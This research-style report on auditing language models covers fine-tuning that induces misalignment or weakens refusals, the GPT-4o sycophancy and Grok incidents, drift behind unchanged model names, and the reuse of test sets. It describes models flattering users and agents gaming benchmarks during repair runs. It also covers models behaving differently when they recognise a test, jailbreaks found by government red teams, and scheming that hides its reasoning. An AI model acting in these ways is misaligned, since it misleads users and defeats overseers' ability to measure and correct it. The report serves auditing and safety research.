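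A short retest could miss changes like this. Domingues and colleagues also put Betley's eight questions to every fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions, although discrimination rose by 0.18 on the longer test. Among pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

The study has several weaknesses. Other language models graded the answers, and one person checked a sample. Each model was trained only once per dataset, so it is unknown how much the results would vary with the random seed. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may be weak evidence that the model is robust, since the fine-tuning method left part of its unusual architecture untouched. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between size and susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein had earlier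 found one. But the largest model in the newer study has 70 billion weights, well below the size at which the earlier study found a consistent effect.

Someone checking the training data might not see the danger. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. However, training on text about evil does not always misalign a model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written web documents about domination and evil characters, and found no reliable effect. When they turned the same content into artificial questions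 and answers, the models did become misaligned. Developers rely heavily on the question-and-answer format in post-training, so the negative result is limited reassurance for them.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Most updates contain no deliberately bad answers, so the experiments closest to ordinary practice are those on a simpler failure, in which a model stops refusing harmful requests after training on innocent data. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that training on ordinary instruction-following datasets weakened refusals. The effect was smaller than that of training on harmful examples, ten of which could undo most of the refusal training in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

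Newer models still have this problem. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Both models became substantially less safe, though training on harmful examples had a larger effect. One explanation, which *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises from several teams, is that refusal training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small portion of the weights, so even unrelated training can disturb it. Toxicity filters don't help, because the training data contains nothing toxic.

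It is hard to predict how much fine-tuning will lower a model's safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 checkpoints from two base models and two general-purpose datasets. Safety results changed, often substantially, with the dataset, the base model and the number of passes through the data, and they also changed with the random seed.

These results may not apply to a major developer's updates. Researchers mostly work with open models and train them on one dataset with no safety examples. A developer preparing a release would normally include safety data and test refusals afterwards, as OpenAI did with the final version of o1. The experiments show that a small update can weaken safeguards, but they don't measure how often this happens when a developer takes these precautions.

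### The GPT-4o and Grok updates

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 is the clearest public case of a routine update with an unwelcome side effect. The new version in ChatGPT was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, praised poor ideas and encouraged people to act on anger or impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

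The update's scores on OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small group of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some of the company's expert testers, who used the model without a fixed list of questions, said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. It edited the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An outside auditor who had only repeated OpenAI's tests would also have passed the update.

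Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, changed just as abruptly without any retraining. Late on 7 July 2025, an update to the software around the model restored old instructions to the prompt for Grok's account on the social network X. The instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Over the next 16 hours, Grok published antisemitic posts and praised Adolf Hitler. In its public apology, xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Its engineers had found the responsible lines by experimenting with the prompt.

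That explanation comes from xAI alone, but it fits how quickly the behaviour started and stopped. An auditor testing the same weights through the API would probably have noticed nothing, as with Anthropic's edit to the Claude Code prompt.

### Drift under an unchanged name

Faults this extreme are easy to notice. Smaller changes show up only when someone repeats the same questions and compares the answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) did this for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first edition of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and far less of its code ran without editing.

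Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that much of this was a change of habit or format. All the numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so neither was really checking. The June version had also begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, and the test counted that code as a failure even when it was correct. Their objection undermines the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but not the finding that its behaviour had changed. Software that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have broken in June because of the added formatting marks.

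Studies of this kind also have to allow for ordinary variation in a model's answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou repeated questions to the same version, the answers disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. It also describes a more recent test by Kirgis and colleagues, who examined ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. OpenAI can point that name at updated versions, so the weights may well have changed between the tests.

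*Auditing a Moving Target*, the largest study so far, examines how long an audit result stays true. Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich had models from five providers act as venture capitalists. Each model read a start-up pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, so any consistent difference in the amount invested was a response to those details. Each run consisted of 25 calls for each of 216 founder profiles, or 5,400 calls. Facchini collected data on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026 and on 18 and 19 October 2026, for a total of 248,400 calls.

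Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit result can go out of date. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it is served, such as by adding a filter or changing a default setting. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model. In both cases, the auditor may be using the same model name and can't tell from the reply that anything has changed.

Only one of the four models in the first round, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. Facchini had requested it as a dated snapshot, which is supposed to stay fixed. The prompts in the two years were identical, character for character. In 2025, the model offered graduates of elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) an average of €16,950 more than graduates of less prestigious ones. In 2026, the gap was €12,966. A preference for founders with French names over those with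 white American names, worth 0.30 standard deviations in 2025, disappeared. The penalty for having studied in China instead of the US shrank by 60%, and the penalty for having studied in Britain shrank by 79%.

These figures are less conclusive than they look. The study used only 36 founder names, and repeated calls with the same name are not independent evidence. After Facchini accounted for this, none of the nine measured effects showed a significant change on its own. A joint test of all nine did find a difference, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time if nothing had changed. A rerun of GPT-4.1 in October 2026 gave almost the same results as the run five weeks earlier. For four of the effects, including the preferences for elite universities and French names, the change over the year was at least four times the change over the five weeks. For three others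 it was no more than twice as large, so ordinary variation could account for it.

The cause of GPT-4.1's change is unknown. In 2025, Facchini's software did not record which version the server reported, and no billing record for GPT-4.1 survives from that month. The only evidence that the first answers came from the snapshot is the code that requested it. OpenAI could have changed its serving software or substituted another model behind the name. Facchini prefers the first explanation, and OpenAI says in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year in ways that can affect output. But no document records such a change in this period, so version drift remains an inference. Facchini also proposed drift after collecting the data from both years, which makes the result weaker evidence than if he had predicted it in advance.

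In the October rerun, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 showed a preference for elite graduates about €34,000 larger than five weeks earlier, though the name, the settings and the version that the server reported had not changed. Facchini ran each model only once on each date, so can't say whether this was a real change or unusually large noise. If it was real, recording the served version would not have revealed it.

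### Replaced models and notice periods

By the following June, the other three models from 2025 were no longer available through the services Facchini had used. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1, had withdrawn it from the type of access used in the audit. Facchini tested their successors and, for OpenAI, compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day. In all four pairs, the successor had a significantly different pattern of preferences. Only the OpenAI comparison isolates the effect of replacement, because the others span a year in which anything else about the service could also have changed.

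In DeepSeek's successor, the bias toward elite degrees moved from the size of the investment to the decision to invest. Among founders who received money, the advantage of an elite degree fell from about €30,400 to €9,400, but the gap in the chance of receiving any money grew from 7 percentage points to 33. The new model would look fairer to an auditor who measured only the amounts.

Facchini then examined how much warning providers give, using 43 passages from the public documents and contracts of six companies. The table shows the stated minimum notice for generally available models and what happened to the models in the study.

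| Company | Stated notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | Gave 3 months for GPT-4.1, which is due to shut down on 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | Gave 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 remains available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 on 14 May 2026 |
| Google | None stated | Gave about 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

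OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy permits a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. No provider promises a full year, which is how long New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool. The companies make these promises in documentation they can edit at any time, and none of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay stable. Facchini read only public documents, and enterprise customers may have better terms. One person did all the coding, with help from a language model.

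Notices of a model's withdrawal give a date. From 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and it announced this in its changelog. Changes to how an unchanged model is served are much harder to trace. Anthropic documented one in July 2026, when it redeployed Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter, but even its promise to keep named versions fixed doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, filters or default settings. An auditor who doesn't read the providers' documentation needs a technical way to detect the change.

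### What tends to stay the same

In Facchini's study, the preference for elite graduates appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers and 13 months. Facchini also tried six different pitches on six models and found clear support for the preference in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini argues that the providers train on similar data, which reflects what investors have rewarded in the past, so a replacement model learns much the same preference. The size of the preference was far less stable, and could more than double from one pitch to another within a single model.

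*A manager and an AI walk into a bar* (2025) also found that GPT-3.5's responses to tests of 18 biases in managerial decisions were largely consistent between an early and a late version. Auditors can therefore be more confident that a bias still exists, and still favours the same people, than that last year's measurement of its size is still correct.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on a set of questions before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers to the same questions would be afterwards. This suggests that the starting model still influences behaviour after an update, but a partial prediction can't replace testing the updated model.

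General capability was the most stable property in the fine-tuning experiments. Six of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original capability scores, including some that had become far more deceptive. On average, willingness to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons changed less than any other behaviour. After a small patch, findings about a model's capabilities are therefore more likely to hold than findings about its honesty or refusals.

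However, the capability scores in that comparison came from fairly easy tests of school science, arithmetic and following simple instructions, and none of the training was meant to make the models more capable. Dangerous-capability tests often require a model to use tools correctly over many steps, and some of the o1 failures that METR considered spurious came from misusing tools. Brief training on tool use could raise such a score considerably, even if the model learned nothing new about the subject of the test.

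## What goes wrong when a model is patched against the audit's own findings?

When a developer trains a model on the failures an auditor reported, the tests that found those failures can no longer measure how common the fault is. The patched model may pass all the tests and still fail on similar requests the auditor never tried.

An auditor can try only a small sample of the requests users might send. The failure rate on that sample is a fair estimate for the rest as long as nobody has adapted the model to the sample. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes this condition as the model's independence from the test set. The model loses that independence when the auditor gives the developer the failed prompts and the developer trains the model to respond correctly to them. When the auditor runs the same prompts again, the new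 score mostly measures whether the model learned those particular responses.

A developer may adapt a model to the auditor's prompts without meaning to cheat, since reported failures are the obvious place to start a repair and leaving a known jailbreak open would be worse. The adaptation can also be indirect. A developer might train on hundreds of variations of the reported prompts, and OpenAI counts close variants of test items in the training data as contamination, just like the items themselves. Or the developer might prepare five patches using unrelated data and release the one that scores best on the auditor's prompts. The prompts never enter the training data, but the developer has still used the test to choose the model being tested.

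### A worked example

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a writing assistant called Quill will help with phishing, and sends it 400 requests for fraudulent emails under various pretexts. Quill complies with 40 of them, or 10%. The auditor gives all 40 to the developer, who trains Quill to refuse them. The patch also fixes a quarter of the failures the auditor had not found, mostly those where the request closely rewords a reported one. Quill still complies with the requests behind the other three quarters, such as those that use the same pretexts in another language.

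| Test set | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| The original 400 prompts | 40 failures (10%) | 0 failures (0%) |
| 400 fresh prompts of the same kind | about 40 failures (10%) | about 30 failures (7.5%) |

The patch made Quill somewhat safer, but an auditor relying on the original prompts would conclude that it had removed the fault entirely. The fresh set gives a much better but still rough estimate, because the number of failures would usually vary between 20 and 40 by chance alone.

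Retesting only the 40 failures can make a useless patch look effective. A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt may fail on one attempt and pass on the next. If each of the 40 prompts had an even chance of failing, about 20 would pass on a second attempt without any patch. The auditor can check for this by rerunning the same prompts on the unpatched snapshot, if the developer has kept it available.

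Auditors can also mislead readers by pooling results from before and after a patch. Suppose an auditor records 20 failures in 200 prompts before the patch and 15 failures in 200 fresh prompts after it. The pooled failure rate is 35 in 400, or 8.75%, but the old version failed on 10% of its prompts and the new version on 7.5%, so the pooled rate isn't accurate for either version.

The pooled figure also depends on when the developer finished the patch. If the patch had arrived after 300 prompts, the expected result would have been about 9.4% for the same two versions of Quill. Adding reruns of old prompts distorts the figure further. An auditor who combined the 400 repaired prompts with 400 fresh ones would report 30 failures in 800, or 3.75%, half the patched model's real failure rate. Reporting each version separately avoids both problems, although each figure then rests on fewer prompts.

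### The reusable holdout

Machine-learning researchers have long known that data set aside for testing, called a holdout set, loses value with use. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping it in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, but few people do.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger with random data. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen as if by coin toss, and used half for training and half as a holdout set. No method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst then selected 500 variables that seemed to be related to the label in both halves and combined them into a predictor. Its accuracy on the holdout set was more than 63%, because the analyst had also used that set to select the variables.

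Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which answers the analyst's questions about the holdout set without showing it to the analyst. Each question asks for an average, such as a failure rate, and the algorithm handles it as follows:

1. It calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two are within a threshold of each other, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that they roughly agree. The algorithm adds a little random noise to the threshold.
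3. If they are further apart, it returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In Quill's case, the 40 reported failures would be part of the training set, and the auditor would keep a private set of prompts as the holdout. The failure rate would be 0% on the developer's own prompts and 7.5% on the private set. Because this gap exceeds the threshold of four percentage points, the algorithm would return a figure near 7.5% and reduce the budget. If the patch had generalised, the developer would have learned that it had, but nothing more.

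Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true value until the budget runs out, even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The number of holdout items required grows roughly as √*B* × ln(*m*) / *τ*², where *B* is the budget, *m* the number of questions and *τ* the permitted error. Adding questions therefore increases this number only slightly, but halving the permitted error roughly quadruples it.

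The constants in that formula make the guarantee useless at the scale of most audits. For ten questions, a permitted error of five percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 4 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. Their own experiment prevented overfitting with 10,000 items and looser settings, but those settings carry no guarantee.

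The theorem also assumes that the holdout items are independent draws from one population. When a red-teamer finds a weakness and keeps exploiting it, the resulting items are not independent. Dwork and colleagues' other method may suit audits better. It allows only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the failure rate exceeds 5%, and limits both how many can be asked and how many can be answered yes.

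### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public ranking. The paper's algorithm publishes a new score only if that score beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the algorithm repeats the previous best, so a team learns nothing from small, lucky gains.

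Exact scores would let a team cheat by submitting many sets of random answers, keeping those that scored better than average, and taking a majority vote among them. After *k* submissions on *n* test items, the vote's score on the public ranking would be too high in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), although it would do no better than guessing on new items. Under the Ladder, the error is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which grows far more slowly with *k*.

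This guarantee is also weak for small test sets. With ten patches and 400 prompts, the expression comes to about 0.27, or 27 percentage points, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee also requires the correct answers to stay secret, and a team with several accounts can get around the limit on what it learns. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams at one developer would create a similar problem if each could submit patches to the same auditor.

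A more basic problem is that the Ladder tracks only the best score so far. That is enough for a competition, but an auditor has to describe the current version of the model. If a later patch raised Quill's failure rate from 7.5% to 20%, the Ladder would still show 7.5%.

### Why reuse often does little harm

Researchers have reused popular test sets for years with less damage than these theories allow for. Dwork's group at first thought otherwise, and *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites contests on the platform Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting, meaning that a model does better on the test items than on new ones.

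Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues later checked 120 Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*). Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout, and a private part, whose scores they see only at the end. Teams that had overfitted would score better on the public part. In most competitions the two scores matched closely, and even among the best submissions they typically differed by less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions included a competition with only 90 public test items and another whose roughly 4,000 brain recordings came from just seven people.

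Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models ranked in almost the same order. Each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. If researchers had merely been adapting their models to the old images, the later models should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

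Blum and Hardt offer an explanation for such results. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder, and learns too little from the test set to overfit badly. This protection is incomplete. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines automated searches for the best training settings, which consult the same validation data repeatedly. About 40% of the searches showed at least some harm from this.

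This evidence is only partly reassuring for auditors. The models kept their ranking on the new images but not their accuracy, and deciding whether a model is safe enough usually depends on its failure rate. An auditor who had promised that a model would recognise at least 80% of images might have been wrong about every model tested.

Training on reported failures is also a more extreme case than anything in the Kaggle study. Competitors saw one score for thousands of items and never saw the correct answers, but a developer who receives 40 failed prompts knows which items to fix and what the model should do with each. Recht and colleagues describe training directly on the test set as the extreme form of adaptation. The size of the test set matters too. Among the Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions had 35,247, but its public test set had nearly 250,000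 items. An audit with 400 prompts is closer in size to the competition with 90 items.

### Repairs that worked on new tests

Patches aimed at a measured fault can generalise if the developer has not seen the test items. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks. Each agent received a description of the fault, the names of three to five benchmarks that measure it, and the model's starting scores, but never saw the test items. The agent trained the model for about half an hour, received new scores, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

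For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark the agents did not know about. Chen and colleagues then ran Petri, an automated tool that tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation, and the repaired models did better than the originals for almost every fault and conversation length. The repairs also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in separate week-long runs the agents reduced all ten faults together in models with 32 and 72 billion weights. In an early trial, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A developer who patches against a single auditor's test set is in a similar position, and would usually have seen the failed items as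 well.

Part of the measured improvement was luck. The winning method for each fault had the best of about 150 scores, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. They used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then ran the final test with Petri because it had played no part in the choice. An auditor who helps a developer choose between patches likewise needs a further set of prompts for the final test.

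Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs from the results. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark. They could do this without seeing the test items because they knew the benchmark's name and could read about it. A human team with a launch date could easily do either, perhaps without thinking of it as cheating.

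### When the model recognises the test

New prompts are less useful if the model has learned to behave well whenever it thinks it is being tested. In a study published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding relevant information. The trained models took fewer covert actions in tests, but their reasoning also showed more signs that they recognised they were being evaluated, which may explain some of the drop. Apollo had given a similar warning in May about any repair of Claude Opus 4.

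*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that an alignment test is useful only if a model's behaviour in the test resembles its behaviour in real use, and that this resemblance fails when the model recognises the test and behaves differently. AISI measures this awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test without prompting, and by asking it directly to tell test transcripts from real ones. Some awareness may be unavoidable, because nobody yet uses these models in the most dangerous situations worth testing.

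A rise in test awareness after a patch doesn't prove that the patch caused it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares two checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3. The later one reasoned more about how the test worked and what the grader wanted, although neither had undergone safety training. GPT-5.5, which had undergone safety training, reasoned about these things less than the later o3 checkpoint, and the researchers could not identify why. They also warn that a model's reasoning in these cases is long and shifts between several guesses, so an auditor can rarely say with confidence that recognising a test caused the model's behaviour.

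An auditor can still roughly correct for test awareness by counting the runs in which each version mentions a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 100 runs before a patch and 1 of 100 afterwards, but mentions a test in 20 runs before and 60 afterwards, and never misbehaves in a run where it mentions one. Among the remaining runs, misbehaviour falls from 10 in 80 (12.5%) to 1 in 40 (2.5%). The patch still seems to have worked, but the improvement is fivefold instead of tenfold, and the patched model's rate is based on only 40 runs. The model may also have recognised some tests without mentioning them.

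If awareness is common enough, too few useful runs may be left. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. This appears to be Apollo's decision about Claude Opus 4.6, for which lack of time was also a reason. The paper also cites experiments in which researchers reduced test-aware behaviour by altering the model's internal activity, but an auditor would need much deeper access than an ordinary API provides to do this.

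### Keeping tests useful after a patch

The most direct remedy is to hold out some tests so that the developer cannot train against them. The auditor of Quill could have split the 400 prompts at random before starting, reported the failures from 200 and kept the other 200 private. After the patch, the reported half would show no failures and the private half about 15, so the auditor would see how little the patch had generalised. OpenAI also recommends private or newly written tasks, and advises evaluators to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

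Held-out tests have drawbacks. The developer learns about only half of the failures, and the auditor has half as many prompts for measuring the patched model. The private set also becomes less useful each time it is used, since every new score helps the developer choose the next patch. An auditor who works through the developer's API sends every prompt to the developer's servers, so the prompts remain private only if the developer agrees not to read or train on them. An auditor also should not withhold a severe failure just to preserve a test. If one of the private prompts produced working instructions for a weapon, the auditor would have to report it and write a replacement.

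The auditor could also report categories of failure and withhold the prompts. For example, it could tell Quill's developer that the assistant writes phishing emails for users who claim to run security training, and how often that pretext works. The developer would then have to write its own examples, so the model would be less likely to simply memorise the auditor's. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment had similar information and found repairs that generalised, though they had several benchmarks to guide them.

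Developers have good reasons to dislike this. Without the prompts, they can't reproduce a failure, dispute the grading or check that a fix works, and on a tight schedule they may spend days looking for something the auditor could have shown them in a minute. A vague category can also lead to an overly broad patch. Quill might start refusing all requests about phishing, including those from people who really train staff to recognise it. The auditor can reduce both problems by sharing two or three examples from each category and excluding them from later tests.

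The auditor can also bring in testers who have not seen the first round of findings. People tend to return to weaknesses they discovered, which the developer has by then repaired. New testers bring other pretexts, languages and habits. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, testers working without a fixed list noticed something odd that the standard evaluations had missed, which suggests why this helps.

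New testers need accounts, training and sometimes security checks, which can easily use up a four-day audit. Changing testers also makes results harder to compare. If the first team broke Quill in 10% of attempts and a second team breaks the patched version in 7.5%, the patch may have helped or the second team may be less skilled. Having the new team attack both versions would settle this, but it doubles their work and requires the developer to keep the old snapshot running.

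## When should developers be allowed to patch during an audit?

Developers can reasonably patch a model while outsiders are looking for faults, but they should stop before an outsider measures how safe the final system is. People disagree about patching mostly because they want different things from an audit. Some want a frozen release candidate so that the result describes a known version, while others want patching so that faults are repaired before release. Some evaluators, including Apollo and METR, think that waiting until just before release to start testing is too late to catch certain dangers, and they want access during training.

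### The case for a frozen release candidate

If the model doesn't change during testing, every result belongs to one known version, and another team can repeat the tests. Knowing the version also helps when the auditor's own setup turns out to be faulty. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for companies that buy security tests, asks whether an evaluator that discovers a misconfigured test harness three months later could tell which runs were affected. In summer 2026, Anthropic had to search more than 141,000 runs of hacking tests, and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. If the model is patched during the audit, a strange result could come from a faulty harness or from a patch, and the auditor would have to work out which.

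A freeze also prevents the developer from training the model on the auditor's prompts during the audit, which would make the pass rate meaningless. However, a developer that saw the same prompts during an audit of its previous model could have trained on them before the new audit began. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need privacy from developers as well as the reverse, partly to protect held-out tests.

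The developer can keep repairing its own copy during a freeze, but outside evaluators then need a second round to test the repaired version, and they seldom have time for one. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days with a model instead of weeks, and that researchers often shared a single connection with strict usage limits.

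### Repeated attack and repair

The best evidence for patching comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. Both describe months of work with AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in which government testers attacked safeguards and the companies repaired them.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week until OpenAI released the two products in July and August.

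AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a system's protections across a wide range of harmful requests. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by fixing software, changing how it enforced its rules, and further training some of its classifiers. It also tested its monitoring system against the jailbreaks AISI had found. If that had been the only test, repairs that worked only on known attacks could have scored well, but AISI kept developing new attacks.

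By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding. These findings are better evidence of improvement than a test showing only that old attacks no longer work. AISI also knew the system far better in August than in May, so its attacks would probably have become easier if the repairs had achieved nothing. But OpenAI's account doesn't include the success rate for each round or the hours spent per jailbreak, so readers can't tell how much the safeguards improved.

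The number of faults also doesn't measure how much risk ordinary users faced, because AISI had advantages that attackers lack. OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI says some of the failures would have been much harder to find without these advantages.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent was quicker. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then tested the released product. In July 2025 it found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but after more analysis it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. In a shorter audit, it might have recorded them as harmless. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of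 hearing about the attack, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention a retest by CAISI.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the institutes found vulnerabilities before and after deployment. Their testers could work with anything from an unprotected model to one with full safeguards, and could see the classifiers' scores for each exchange. During critical phases, Anthropic was in daily contact with them.

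Anthropic patched some faults individually, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. A developer is much more likely to do this when it learns of a fault early than two days before launch.

Anthropic concluded that single evaluations are useful but that longer collaborations uncover more complex vulnerabilities. The same post mentions a universal jailbreak that the testers had recently found and Anthropic was still using to improve its defences. The work had improved the safeguards, but not to the point where an outsider could certify them.

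Both companies wrote these accounts themselves. AISI and NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirmed the collaborations and referred readers to the companies' posts for the findings. AISI's broader results from December 2025 are consistent with the companies' accounts. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that safeguards had improved across the industry, but AISI could still bypass them in every system it tested.

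### Assessing the training run

Some faults may be easier to find before training ends. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes this argument about scheming, the behaviour Apollo tested for in Claude Opus 4.

Apollo argues that a careful auditor could catch a scheming model by examining its final version just before release, unless both of two conditions hold. The model must be good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it does nothing obviously wrong while the developer is watching. Its reasoning must also be too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier, less capable checkpoint might fail one of these conditions, because it schemes clumsily or because its written reasoning is still plain.

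Suppose a developer reads the reasoning of a coding model called Tern at three training checkpoints. At the first, Tern considers deceiving its graders in 8 of 100 tasks. The developer adds training examples with more honest reasoning, and the number falls to 2 at the second checkpoint. The developer adds more examples, and the final version shows no such reasoning. An auditor who saw all three checkpoints, rather than only the final version's 100 clean tasks, would ask whether Tern has stopped deceiving its graders or has only stopped writing about it.

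Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment, each requiring different access:

- In a checkpoint evaluation, the assessor tests intermediate checkpoints, or sends tests for the developer to run on them.
- In a data inspection, the assessor examines what the model learned from, including its practice tasks, its attempts at them and the rewards it received.
- In a process review, the developer records each change it made during training and what prompted it, and the assessor examines the record.

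The process review deals with patching. Apollo accepts that each patch may be entirely reasonable, but warns that many patches in a row amount to an optimisation process. A developer who keeps responding to worrying reasoning by adding examples of nicer reasoning will eventually train the model to produce nice reasoning. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this is acceptable. A log of the patches would at least let an outsider see how much patching had occurred.

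The argument depends on scheming being substantially easier to detect during training than afterwards. Apollo Research considers this likely but is very uncertain. Access to earlier checkpoints would not help if a model schemed without showing it at any stage, and would add little if the final model schemed clumsily. The method is also hard to validate, since nobody has observed a scheming model of this kind outside an experiment. Checkpoints can also raise false alarms. Apollo says that a rise and later fall in ordinary faults, such as deceiving users, is weaker evidence of competent scheming.

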